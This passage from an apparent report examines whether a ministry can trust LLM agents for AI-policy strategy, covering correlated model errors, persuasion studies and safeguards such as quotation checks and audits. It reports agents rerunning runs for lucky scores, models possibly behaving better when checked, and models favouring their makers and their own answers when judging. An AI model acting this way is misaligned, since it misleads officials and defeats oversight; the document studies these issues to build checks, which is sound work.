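| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula applies to averages, but unanimous answers can mislead in the same way. If ten models are each right on 70 percent of yes/no questions, their errors are independent, and all ten agree, the answer is almost certainly right (99.98 percent). But suppose that on 60 percent of questions all ten give the same answer, perhaps because they learned it from the same source, and on the rest they answer independently. The correlation between any two models is then 0.6, and a unanimous answer is right about 70.6 percent of the time,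 barely more often than a single model's answer.

In practice, different models' errors are highly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. This happened more often when both models were accurate overall. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company has publicly stated a connection between them, so an official who picked these two models to get independent opinions would have had no way of knowing that their errors were nearly identical.

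Some of this overlap may come from the test questions. Accurate models mostly miss the hardest questions, and a hard question may have one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in its answer key. Even so, choosing the two best models on a leaderboard is a poor way to get two different views.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three also tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. The figure of 1.2 doesn't account for this shared bias, and averaging the models' forecasts doesn't reduce it.

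The correlation of 0.77 overstates how alike the models' mistakes are. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, so part of every error comes from the event being unpredictable. If an event has a 30 percent chance and then happens, two perfect forecasters who said 30 percent are both off by 0.7, and over many such questions their errors would correlate perfectly. But some of the models' errors were avoidable. Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 for the best model, although the users made their forecasts at the time and could look things up.

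### When combining models still helps

Even so, combining models can produce better forecasts than relying on one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain why with an identity that holds for any set of forecasts $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ with average $\bar{p}$ and outcome $y$:

$$(\bar{p} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - \bar{p})^2.$$

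The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus a measure of how much they disagree. If one model gives a bill a 60 percent chance of passing, another gives it 90 percent and the bill passes, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast of 75 percent has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the measure of disagreement. Whenever forecasts disagree, their average has a lower squared error than they do on average, but here its error is still much higher than the better model's.

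Aitchison's team at the forecasting company Mantic tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 was only third best alone. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The team used the same questions to choose the best combination and to score it, and gives no margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

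Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asking whether two weaker models could match a stronger one without using its forecasts. They formed 16 groups of models from ForecastBench data, and the models in each group had answered at least 1,000 questions in common. They used half of the questions to learn how much weight to give each model in a pair, then tested the result on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the group's best model.

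That is less useful than it sounds, because the researchers identified the successful pairs after seeing the test scores. With learned weights, 28 percent of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best model, compared with only 6 percent with a simple average. The number of successful groups rose from 11 with two models to 12 with three, then was back at 11 with four or five. The gains were also much larger in finance, where 82 percent of pairs succeeded, than in politics, where 22 percent did. The best finance forecasters were easier to beat because their Brier scores were 0.21 or worse, little better than always forecasting 50 percent.

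These results are compatible with high correlations. Two equally good models with an error correlation of 0.6 count as only 1.25 independent ones, but averaging them still cuts the error variance by a fifth. That can be enough to beat a third model that is slightly better than either. The learned weights in this study didn't have to add up to one, so unlike averaging, they could lower all of a pair's forecasts if both models tended to overestimate. Peng and colleagues found that correcting each model separately would not generally explain the gains, so the pairs must also have contributed different information.

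Combining models works when they make different mistakes and there are enough scored questions to learn which model to trust. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), letting models discuss a question improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. A ministry can meet both conditions for short-term forecasts but not for recommendations on AI law, because nobody has a thousand past recommendations with known outcomes from which to learn how much to trust each model. If the ministry checks a recommendation with several models, it should give their agreement little weight.

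### Can a machine that favours the average have an original idea?

*Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, argues that homogeneous output results from how language models work. Felin and Holweg made a similar argument about prediction and theory, but this paper emphasizes how often patterns occur. During training, a model learns common patterns faster and more firmly than rare ones. When it writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the usual sampling methods exclude most of the unlikely ones. Its answers therefore stay close to what is most common in existing writing on the subject.

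This makes models excellent at summarizing, applying familiar frameworks and recombining known ideas. But a strategy that gives a company a lasting advantage has to be rare, because otherwise competitors would already be using it, and it often contradicts what most people in the industry believe. Ideas that contradict several of these beliefs at once should be the hardest for a model to reach.

The paper's main example is the first iPhone, which had no physical keyboard, a sealed battery, a glass screen, something close to a desktop operating system, and no support for faster 3G networks. Each choice went against the accepted wisdom of 2006. According to the paper, a model trained on texts from that time would have proposed a better BlackBerry, and one trained on the physics of 1905 would have kept absolute time and the ether, both of which Einstein rejected. One could tell a model to reject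 a particular belief, but the paper argues that nobody knows in advance which beliefs to reject. It concludes that models with the current architecture will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs.

The iPhone case is weaker evidence than it looks. If the five choices had been unrelated and a model had a one in ten chance of making each, it would have made all five once in 100,000 attempts on average. But the choices were related, since a designer who has decided that people will use their fingers on a large screen has a reason to drop the keyboard and to want a surface that doesn't scratch. Reasoning from one unusual premise can lead to several unusual conclusions. The example also benefits from hindsight, since many products that went against their industry's beliefs failed, and Apple added 3G a year later.

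Mathematics provides a more decisive test. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with the model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Both results overturned conjectures that had stood for decades, so the models can't have reached them by repeating the most common view. The claim that language models will never make scientific breakthroughs is false, at least for mathematics.

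A defender of the paper could answer that a counterexample works within existing definitions, while relativity changed the definitions of space and time. But this answer makes the claim much narrower, and the argument from frequency still fails because it was supposed to rule out counterexamples to accepted beliefs too.

What mathematics has and strategy mostly lacks is a way to check. Say a model finds the right approach once in 1,000 attempts. In 10,000 attempts it is almost certain to find it at least once, and if a program can verify each attempt, it doesn't matter how rare the success was. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, and a computer checked the resulting proof. (Credit for the method is disputed, so this case is better evidence for the value of checking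 than for originality.)

If agents wrote 10,000 proposals for governing frontier AI and ten were brilliant, no program could pick out the ten. An official who chose the proposal that most of the agents favoured would get the conventional one, and one who asked another model to choose would get whichever it rated most plausible. The paper's pessimism is therefore more convincing about whether a ministry could recognize and use a brilliant strategy than about whether a model could generate one. Epoch's finding that models reuse existing ideas in research tasks fits this, as does the generic business advice.

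Some policy ideas can be partly checked. A program can test whether a proposed rule covers the intended models in a list of past releases, and a lawyer can find contradictions in a draft. A ministry has the best chance of getting unusual ideas from a model when those ideas can be tested in these ways.

### One blind spot in a small field

Homogenization is likely to harm AI governance more than it harms business. Suppose ten organizations advise governments on frontier AI, and each has a 10 percent chance of noticing some overlooked danger. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is $0.9^{10} \approx 35$ percent. If they all rely on one model and notice the danger only when it appears in the model's output, that chance rises to 90 percent. Testing any one report would show no decline, because each organization is still as likely to notice the danger as before.

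This is a realistic worry because the field is small. A few developers supply most of the facts about frontier models, staff move between the organizations that interpret those facts, and a single dataset can support several papers. Other researchers have built on the MIT project's classifications of governance documents, including the doubtful "governance failure" category. A research agent that found only the later paper could easily repeat its conclusions without the MIT project's warning. The agent's report might then appear in another agent's search as an additional source.

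There is still little direct evidence that models are making experts' conclusions more alike. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards what the models would predict, but they also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models. But the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models, whereas officials working outside their specialty have more.

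Human reviewers may not be fully independent of the models. In the same study, the models' answers tended to be too high on largely the same subjects where people's answers had been too high before ChatGPT existed. The match could be a coincidence, since there were only five subject categories, but it would make sense because the models were trained on what people wrote. An AI policy expert who has read the same reports a model was trained on may find its mistakes reasonable.

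When a company follows bad generic advice, it loses ground to competitors that didn't, and others can learn from the difference. Governments can learn in a similar way when one country requires outside testing and another doesn't, but not if similar models lead them all to the same law. Common rules do let a developer meet one set of requirements more cheaply than twenty, and governments may reasonably decide that this is worth more than the chance to learn from each other's mistakes. They can only make that choice if they know that their advice came from similar models.

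## Whether strategy work can be delegated when its conclusions are hard to check

Even a ministry that knows where its advice comes from has to decide how much strategic work to hand over. Sceptics have a short argument for handing over none of it:

1. It is reasonable to delegate work only if you can check the result, or if whoever does the work has a good record on similar tasks.
2. Strategic conclusions are hard to check, and they seldom resolve, so nobody can build up a record on them.
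3. Success on tasks that people can check does not carry over to tasks that they can't.
4. Therefore, nobody should delegate strategy work to a language model.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three are too strong.

### Judging the process as well as the result

People can have grounds for relying on someone's work besides checks and records. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research (research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, you could evaluate a string theory textbook by reading it and trying to understand its claims, or by looking at the professors' reputations and the peer review, which is all most people can do.

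People can learn how reliable a model is by measuring how its performance changes as tasks get harder. For example, if they can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how well it will do on level 3. Better tools for looking inside models might also show whether a model is giving the best answer it can.

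Carlsmith points out that researchers often have good reason to believe a colleague is trying to do good work, and that they may find it harder to get such evidence about an AI. For now, the evidence about models is weaker. Epoch's training experiment shows why this matters, because its agents reran nearly identical runs to get lucky scores. Testing a model on easier problems, where people can check its answers, also fails if the model deliberately behaves better when it can be checked.

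The ministry also needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. If it asks for 20 objections to its testing law, an official can discard the bad ones in a few minutes, so the model doesn't need a track record. But if it asks whether to pass the law, a bad answer may never be noticed.

### Which conclusions people can check

Strategy includes several kinds of research, some of which people can check quite well. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The examples in this table come from the ministry's question about outside testing.

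| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By whether a precise measure improved | Which compute threshold best separates dangerous models from harmless ones in a list of past releases |
| Normal science | By experiments, data and mathematics | Whether outside testers find flaws that developers missed |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Whether a testing law would make governments complacent about much more capable systems |

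Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research, which for him includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate. He is therefore more optimistic about automating empirical work, and hopes automated empirical researchers can then develop better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

Much AI governance research is empirical in this sense. But a recommendation is as hard to check as the hardest claim it depends on. If the case against a testing law is that it would make governments complacent, even excellent data on what testers find won't settle whether the law is a good idea.

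Critics of this optimism reply that people can verify an insight once a model produces it, but can't verify that nothing is missing. For example, an official might ask a model whether a briefing leaves out anything important. The official can usually judge whether any omission the model lists is important, but has nothing to evaluate if the response is only that the briefing looks complete.

The answer is still worth something if the ministry knows how often the model notices gaps. Say half of all draft briefings lack an important consideration, and the model notices 60 percent of these gaps and never raises a false alarm. When it reports no gap, the chance that there is one falls from 50 percent to

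$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29 \text{ percent}.$$

The ministry could estimate the 60 percent by deleting important points from good briefings and counting how often the model notices. It could give human analysts the same test, since a model that misses no more than they do may be good enough. But the test can't measure how often either would miss a new danger, because the ministry can only delete points that someone has already thought of.

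Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems also hold back other valuable uses of AI, since this gives companies a strong incentive to solve them. But he adds that companies may solve them too late for alignment research, or solve only the easier versions. A company can make a lot of money selling help with biology or programming without finding out whether its model gives good advice on an AI testing law.

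### Whether skill carries over

Some evidence supports the claim that success on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to work that is hard to check. For example, two models with the same score on a general index did very different work for Epoch.

Some people do excellent work when they get fast feedback and poor work when they don't. An experiment can quickly show a researcher that an idea was wrong, but the same researcher can hold a bad view about the next 20 years of AI for most of a career. Audiences often ask AI safety researchers about the big picture and give the answers more weight than they deserve, because the researchers are good at experiments. A strong research record is some evidence of strategic judgement, but far from enough. Developers train language models heavily on tasks that a program can mark, so there is reason to be at least as cautious about the models' strategic judgement.

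Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for analysing decisions, takes the opposite view in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025). He expects existing AI technology to be enough for sophisticated strategic advice. He notes that models have improved at hard-to-verify aspects of programming, such as writing simple code that fits well into a larger project. If learning to pass tests can also make models better at design, learning to forecast may also make them better at strategy.

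He also proposes ways to assess strategic skill indirectly. The stronger ones are to have a model predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberation, play complex strategy games, and make forecasts that can be scored. The lighter ones include checking its arguments for consistency and accuracy, checking any mathematics, comparing the answers of larger and smaller models, and requiring detailed reasons for surprising claims.

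Forecasting is the most useful of these tests for the ministry, although there is much less evidence on the conditional and long-term forecasts that policy depends on. Predicting experts' conclusions shows whether a model can match those conclusions, including the mistaken ones, and games don't test how well a model chooses goals. The lighter checks can expose bad work, but a strategy can be consistent, accurate and well explained and still be wrong.

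Passing several weak tests can justify more confidence in a model than passing one. To use invented numbers, suppose the ministry starts out 30 percent confident that a model is a good strategist, and that good strategists pass each of the three stronger tests 90 percent of the time and poor ones 50 percent of the time. One pass raises its confidence to about 44 percent. Three passes would raise it to about 71 percent if the tests were independent, but the real figure would be lower because the same general ability helps with games, forecasts and predicting experts. Indirect tests will probably justify some confidence in a model, but not enough to skip the review.

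One commenter on Gooen's post suggests waiting ten years and then having the most trusted AI grade today's recommendations. This would produce a track record even on questions that events never settle. But the ministry would get the grades long after its decision, and it would have to trust the future AI's strategic judgement. The sceptics doubt that anyone can establish that kind of trust.

The premises support a narrower conclusion than the sceptics draw, which is that a ministry shouldn't adopt a model's recommendation just because the model does well at other things. The ministry can still delegate the parts of the work that people can check, and ask the model for ideas and objections on the rest.

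### Human experts are hard to check too

Ministries have long taken strategic advice they could not verify. If this difficulty ruled out delegating strategy work to language models, it would also rule out delegating it to consultants and professors. Gooen argues that human intellectuals face much the same verification problems, especially on speculative questions. He adds that most executives spend less than 20 percent of their time on high-level strategy, so their success may be weak evidence of their skill at it. What counts as "top expert" work is also unclear in a young field, because researchers disagree about which existing work is good.

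This is a strong argument against an outright ban. The ministry should compare the model with the person who would otherwise do the work, who may be a tired official with two days to do it.

But advice that can't be checked is riskier from a model than from a person, partly because people's errors vary more. An adviser with an odd view of outside testing has to defend it to colleagues who don't share it. Departments that all use the same model lose much of this protection.

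People also have reputations and can be held responsible. Deloitte had to refund part of its fee after inventing references, and a consultant who expects such consequences has a reason to be careful. But bad conduct damages a reputation more readily than bad judgement does. The eminent analysts who disagreed about the cold war could all keep their standing because few of their claims were tested. A model's developer has a reputation too, but one poor recommendation to one ministry is unlikely to damage it.

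*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), from a journal's special issue on the subject, concludes that AI should make strategy more effective without replacing human responsibility. A minister will remain answerable for a testing law with or without AI advice, but this accountability does little to improve the decision if neither the minister nor anyone on the staff can tell good advice from bad.

Gooen thinks people worry too much about losing control through delegation, and compares strategy to engineering. Few people examine the mechanical choices behind their refrigerator, and they are better off leaving those choices to experts. However, a country may not notice for years that its AI strategy is bad, whereas people soon notice when a refrigerator doesn't keep food cold.

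### Whether a careful reader is check enough

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that having a competent person read the argument closely is enough of a safeguard when nobody can verify a recommendation directly. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model.

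The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average, they moved people's views 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The models moved people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Having the debaters coached by the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the models' replies to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

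Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought that persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

A deep research report can contain far more than 37 claims, and an official might find it convincing just because it makes so many, even if they are wrong. Knowledge of the subject may offer only limited protection, since the models' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

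The experiment probably makes the problem look worse than it would be in a ministry's review. The researchers instructed the models to persuade members of the public recruited online, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A specialist with a week and access to the sources should do much better, but the study didn't test that. The models' effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, though a ministry often has to decide sooner than that.

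The experiment does show that feeling convinced is poor evidence that an argument is good. A careful reader can catch a claim that its source doesn't support by checking the source. But the judgement that a testing law's benefits outweigh its costs has no source to check, so the reader has to rely more on how persuasive the case seems.

### When the model's developer has a stake

Another problem for the ministry is that the companies that would have to obey a testing law also make the models that would advise on it. A model biased towards OpenAI's interests might still support such a law, since OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory independent assessment.

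Few studies have tested whether models favour their makers, and most are recent. The most direct test is in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026). Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss the stories in response to 25 kinds of prompt. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance and adjusted for some stories being worse than others and some models being more favourable to every company.

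Models from four companies favoured their own maker. On a scale where 1 would be the greatest possible favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no significant effect. Anthropic's figure corresponds to about 0.2 points on the judges' five-point scale, which is too small to notice in a single answer and took thousands of answers to detect.

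One prompt was close to a policy question. It included an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and the question of whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered no: "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." That answer is defensible, since the allegation came from a competitor. Finke and Casper picked it as an extreme example, so it isn't typical.

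For all four companies, the newest model tested showed the least favouritism. This may be real progress or a coincidence, or the newer models may have been better at recognizing a test. The study can't show where the favouritism comes from. A company might train it in deliberately or cause it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing. A model might also develop it without anyone encouraging it.

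A bias can also affect which sources a model selects. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used requests from a user who had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another. The user asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 percent of runs when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also leaned more towards leaving when Anthropic made the offer.

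A citation check would not catch this kind of bias in a review of testing laws. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 percent of its responses when the offer came from Anthropic. Most of the other models mentioned a possible bias in less than 1 percent of runs. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their maker on this task, and Google's leaned slightly against theirs. But Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies.

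The same problem can arise when a model checks other models' work. Betley's team had coding agents choose the best of several answers, all written by one model but labelled as coming from different models. Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 more often than answers labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of questions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses the possibility that models prefer their own writing because it is familiar. Familiarity can't explain the effect of the labels in the coding agents' choices, since one model wrote all the answers.

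None of these studies measured whether a full policy report favours the interests of the company whose model wrote it. The ministry could check for this by comparing reports from several companies' models. That would help reveal favouritism towards one company, but not a bias all the companies share, such as one against rules that delay new releases.

### Which questions can wait for better AI

The ministry could also postpone some strategic questions until AI can answer them well. Some AI strategy researchers recommend that people concentrate on decisions in the next few years and put off most work on later problems, such as how to divide up resources in space. They argue that AI may eventually increase the capacity for strategy research a hundredfold, which would make most of today's work on those problems redundant. They guess this will take about five years, but think it could take anywhere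 from 1.5 to 15.

How much to postpone depends on how likely the help is to arrive in time. Let $p$ be the probability that AI does 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer. If extra work is worth less the more has already been done, work today keeps roughly

$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{100}$$

of the value it would have if no such help were coming. At $p = 0.5$, it keeps about half its value, so a question that is more than twice as important as the alternatives would still deserve attention now. At $p = 0.9$, it keeps only about 11 percent.

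Critics doubt that $p$ is as high as 0.9 for many questions. The people who need the analysis might not have access to the best systems, or might have to decide early. AI might also become excellent at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work. Supporters reply that if AI transforms research in general, some of these questions will become so easy that 0.9 is a cautious estimate.

Leaving a conceptual question to a future AI also assumes that people will be able to trust its answer. Working on part of the question now could help with that, just as knowing how to do a job makes it easier to hire someone for it.

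*What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, a short forum post, warns that people may defer to AI too much or too little. Its author wants to separate the questions that people ought to answer themselves from those that AI can answer well and safely. People should decide how much risk the UK accepts in return for earlier access to new models, however good the models become. AI may soon help to answer the empirical question of whether outside testing finds dangerous flaws. But the ministry needs to start collecting the evidence now, because a future model will have little to analyse if nobody records what testers find and how much access they get.

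## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

The ministry can't put off its brief on outside testing until models improve, so it has to check the work of the models it has.

### Putting each claim next to a quotation

The most direct check is for unsupported citations. The model attaches to every claim a passage copied word for word from the source, and a program confirms that the passage appears there. A person or another model then decides whether the passage supports every part of the claim, without having to search the whole document. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that developers should build research agents around such links between claims and passages, because people will check reports at scale only if checking takes little effort.

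*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write investment reports, describes an error that quoting the source would have exposed. One report stated that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Between 10 and 20 percent of the claims in the agents' reports could not be verified from their citations.

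In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models supply such quotations. The models answered 222 questions using four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. This table shows results for five of the models. The last column also counts claims for which another model found the missing evidence in the sections the first model had read.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Supported after a second search |
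|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most failures came from quotations that covered only part of a claim. For instance, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation supported only the advice about aspirin, not the timing. A failed quotation is therefore a reason to recheck the claim, not proof that the claim is false. Asking for quotations that support every point of a claim improved the results for most models.

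These conditions were favourable because the questions came from the guidelines and there was always something to quote. The method can also catch human mistakes. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, required an exact quotation for each of 15 numerical claims in a study's draft criteria, and five of the claims failed that check.

The program's part takes almost no time, but the reading takes longer and still leaves gaps. A quotation can match a claim perfectly even when the source is wrong or out of date, and it does not show what the report left out. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that no benchmark yet tests the whole chain from the claim through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

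### What a random audit can find

If the ministry can't check every claim, it can check a random sample. This is meant to detect careless work throughout a report. Once the report is finished, a computer program should draw the sample, because an official who chooses the claims will tend to choose easy ones.

Suppose a report contains $N$ claims, $K$ of them are wrong, and the official checks $n$ at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

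$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

With 4 wrong claims out of 200 and a sample of 30, this is

$$1 - \frac{170 \times 169 \times 168 \times 167}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197} \approx 0.48.$$

So the audit is slightly more likely than not to miss all four errors. The official would have to check 105 claims to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

An audit is better at showing that the error rate is below some limit. If a share $p$ of claims is wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen claims are all right is about $(1-p)^{60}$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 4.9 percent. Finding no errors in 60 claims therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 5 percent. A report of 200 claims could pass this audit and still contain eight errors.

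Both calculations assume that the official recognizes every wrong claim. If the official recognizes only 60 percent of them, the chance of finding an error in the sample of 30 falls from 48 to 32 percent, and the limit on the error rate for the sample of 60 rises from about 5 to about 8 percent.

The official should check every claim that the recommendation depends on instead of relying on a random sample. If the recommendation depends on ten of the 200 claims and one of those ten is wrong, a random sample of 30 has only a 15 percent chance of including the wrong one. Checking all ten is certain to include it and takes a third of the work. To list these claims, the official can ask of each claim in the report whether the recommendation would change if it were false. The list would include the claim that outside testers can already publish whatever they find, but not the year in which a think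 tank was founded. A colleague should make a separate list, because the official may overlook an assumption that the report never states.

### Models as checkers

A model can compare 200 claims with their quotations in minutes, and there is good evidence that models do this narrow task well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model that judged support agreed closely with two human annotators (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81), about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) examined two models that could use tools, one of which made unsupported claims in 33 of 512 cases and the other in none of 512. In a separate experiment, automatic checking reduced the number of errors by 10 across 64 cases and never turned a right answer into a wrong one. With zero harmful changes in 64 cases, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 4.6 percent, by the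 same arithmetic as in the audit.

Checking is less trustworthy when a model has to rate an answer's quality, because models tend to prefer their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this preference is hard to measure, since a model may rate its own text highly because it really is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing the rank a model gave its own medical answer with the average rank other models gave the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. A grading rubric didn't remove the effect, and telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places.

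Familiarity may be part of the cause, since *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier research in which models that were better at recognizing their own output also favoured it more. It also describes research in which the bias grew when models repeatedly revised their own work. If a ministry has one model write, criticize and rewrite a brief, the model may therefore make the prose smoother and rate it more highly without improving the brief.

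Zhang and colleagues found no sign that their main judge favoured its own answers. It had to decide whether a passage supported a claim, which probably depends less on preference than ranking whole answers does. The ministry should therefore ask narrow questions and use a checker from a different company, although the two models may still make the same mistakes.

For questions with a definite answer, the checker can also work out its own answer before seeing the one it has to judge. Gozel describes an earlier experiment by Zhou in which a judge that could see a wrong answer while reasoning step by step accepted it 72 percent of the time. A judge that had to commit to its own answer first accepted wrong answers 1.2 percent of the time.

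The method depends on the checker being right. Gozel tried it on short programming tasks, and it worked completely on one where the checker's own solution was correct. On another, the checker's solution was wrong, and committing to it first made the results worse. The more expensive model was not always the better checker, since a smaller model reliably solved a task that the more expensive one usually failed. Testing each model on the tasks beforehand cost between 3 and 15 pence. The ministry could test models in the same way on factual questions about AI law, but it has no answer key for whether to pass a testing law.

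### Other wordings, other models and the case against

Opposed framings test whether a conclusion depends on how the question is worded. The official asks a neutral question, then asks in separate conversations why outside testing should be compulsory and why it should not. If the verdict changes, the official knows not to rely on it. Comparing the lists of sources can also help, because a document that appears under only one wording may be one the neutral search missed.

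Experiments such as Allen and Peterson's show that wording can change a model's estimates, which is the effect this safeguard is meant to detect. The claim that officials make better decisions when they compare the answers is based on reasoning rather than experiments. The safeguard needs only two extra runs, but it won't reveal a fixed bias, which produces the same wrong answer under every wording.

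Running the question on different companies' models is meant to catch chance errors, gaps in coverage and favouritism towards one developer. Each agent should get the same neutral question and no access to the others' reports. The official then compares the claims each conclusion depends on. If a second model repeats 60 percent of the first model's errors, the comparison can expose the other 40 percent, so disagreements are good places to check for mistakes. Agreement deserves much less weight, because a group of models with correlated errors is equivalent to only a few independent ones. The evidence for combining models is good for short-term forecasts, but recommendations can't be scored in the same way. The evidence that it improves coverage is suggestive, since different tools often find different sources.

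A commissioned counter-case is meant to catch conclusions that are stronger than their evidence, a problem that can occur even when every citation is sound. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured this problem in seven systems. They extracted each report's main conclusions, then had one agent search the cited documents for support and another search them for anything that limited or contradicted each conclusion. A model then scored how far each conclusion went beyond the combined evidence.

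In one case, a report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than another. A paper it cited showed that the favoured method won when people compared the pictures, but a table in the same paper showed that it scored lower on a standard test. The report left the second result out of its conclusion.

Every system materially overstated at least 22 percent of its conclusions on every set of questions. The share was about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, and between 85 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. A model did the scoring, so the differences between systems are more informative than the exact percentages.

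The ministry can copy the second agent's job by giving a model from another company the draft's main conclusions and asking for the strongest evidence against each one, with exact quotations. An official then decides which objections are sound. Singha Roy and colleagues show that such a search can find real overstatements, but they used it to measure the problem, not to repair reports. Simply telling an agent to look for opposing evidence had mixed results in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

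The search for objections should also go beyond the report's own sources, or it will miss whatever the first agent never found. Models can be very persuasive, so a long counter-case could easily replace one unjustified conclusion with another. The official should instead ask for a few short objections that someone can check.

### What human reviewers catch

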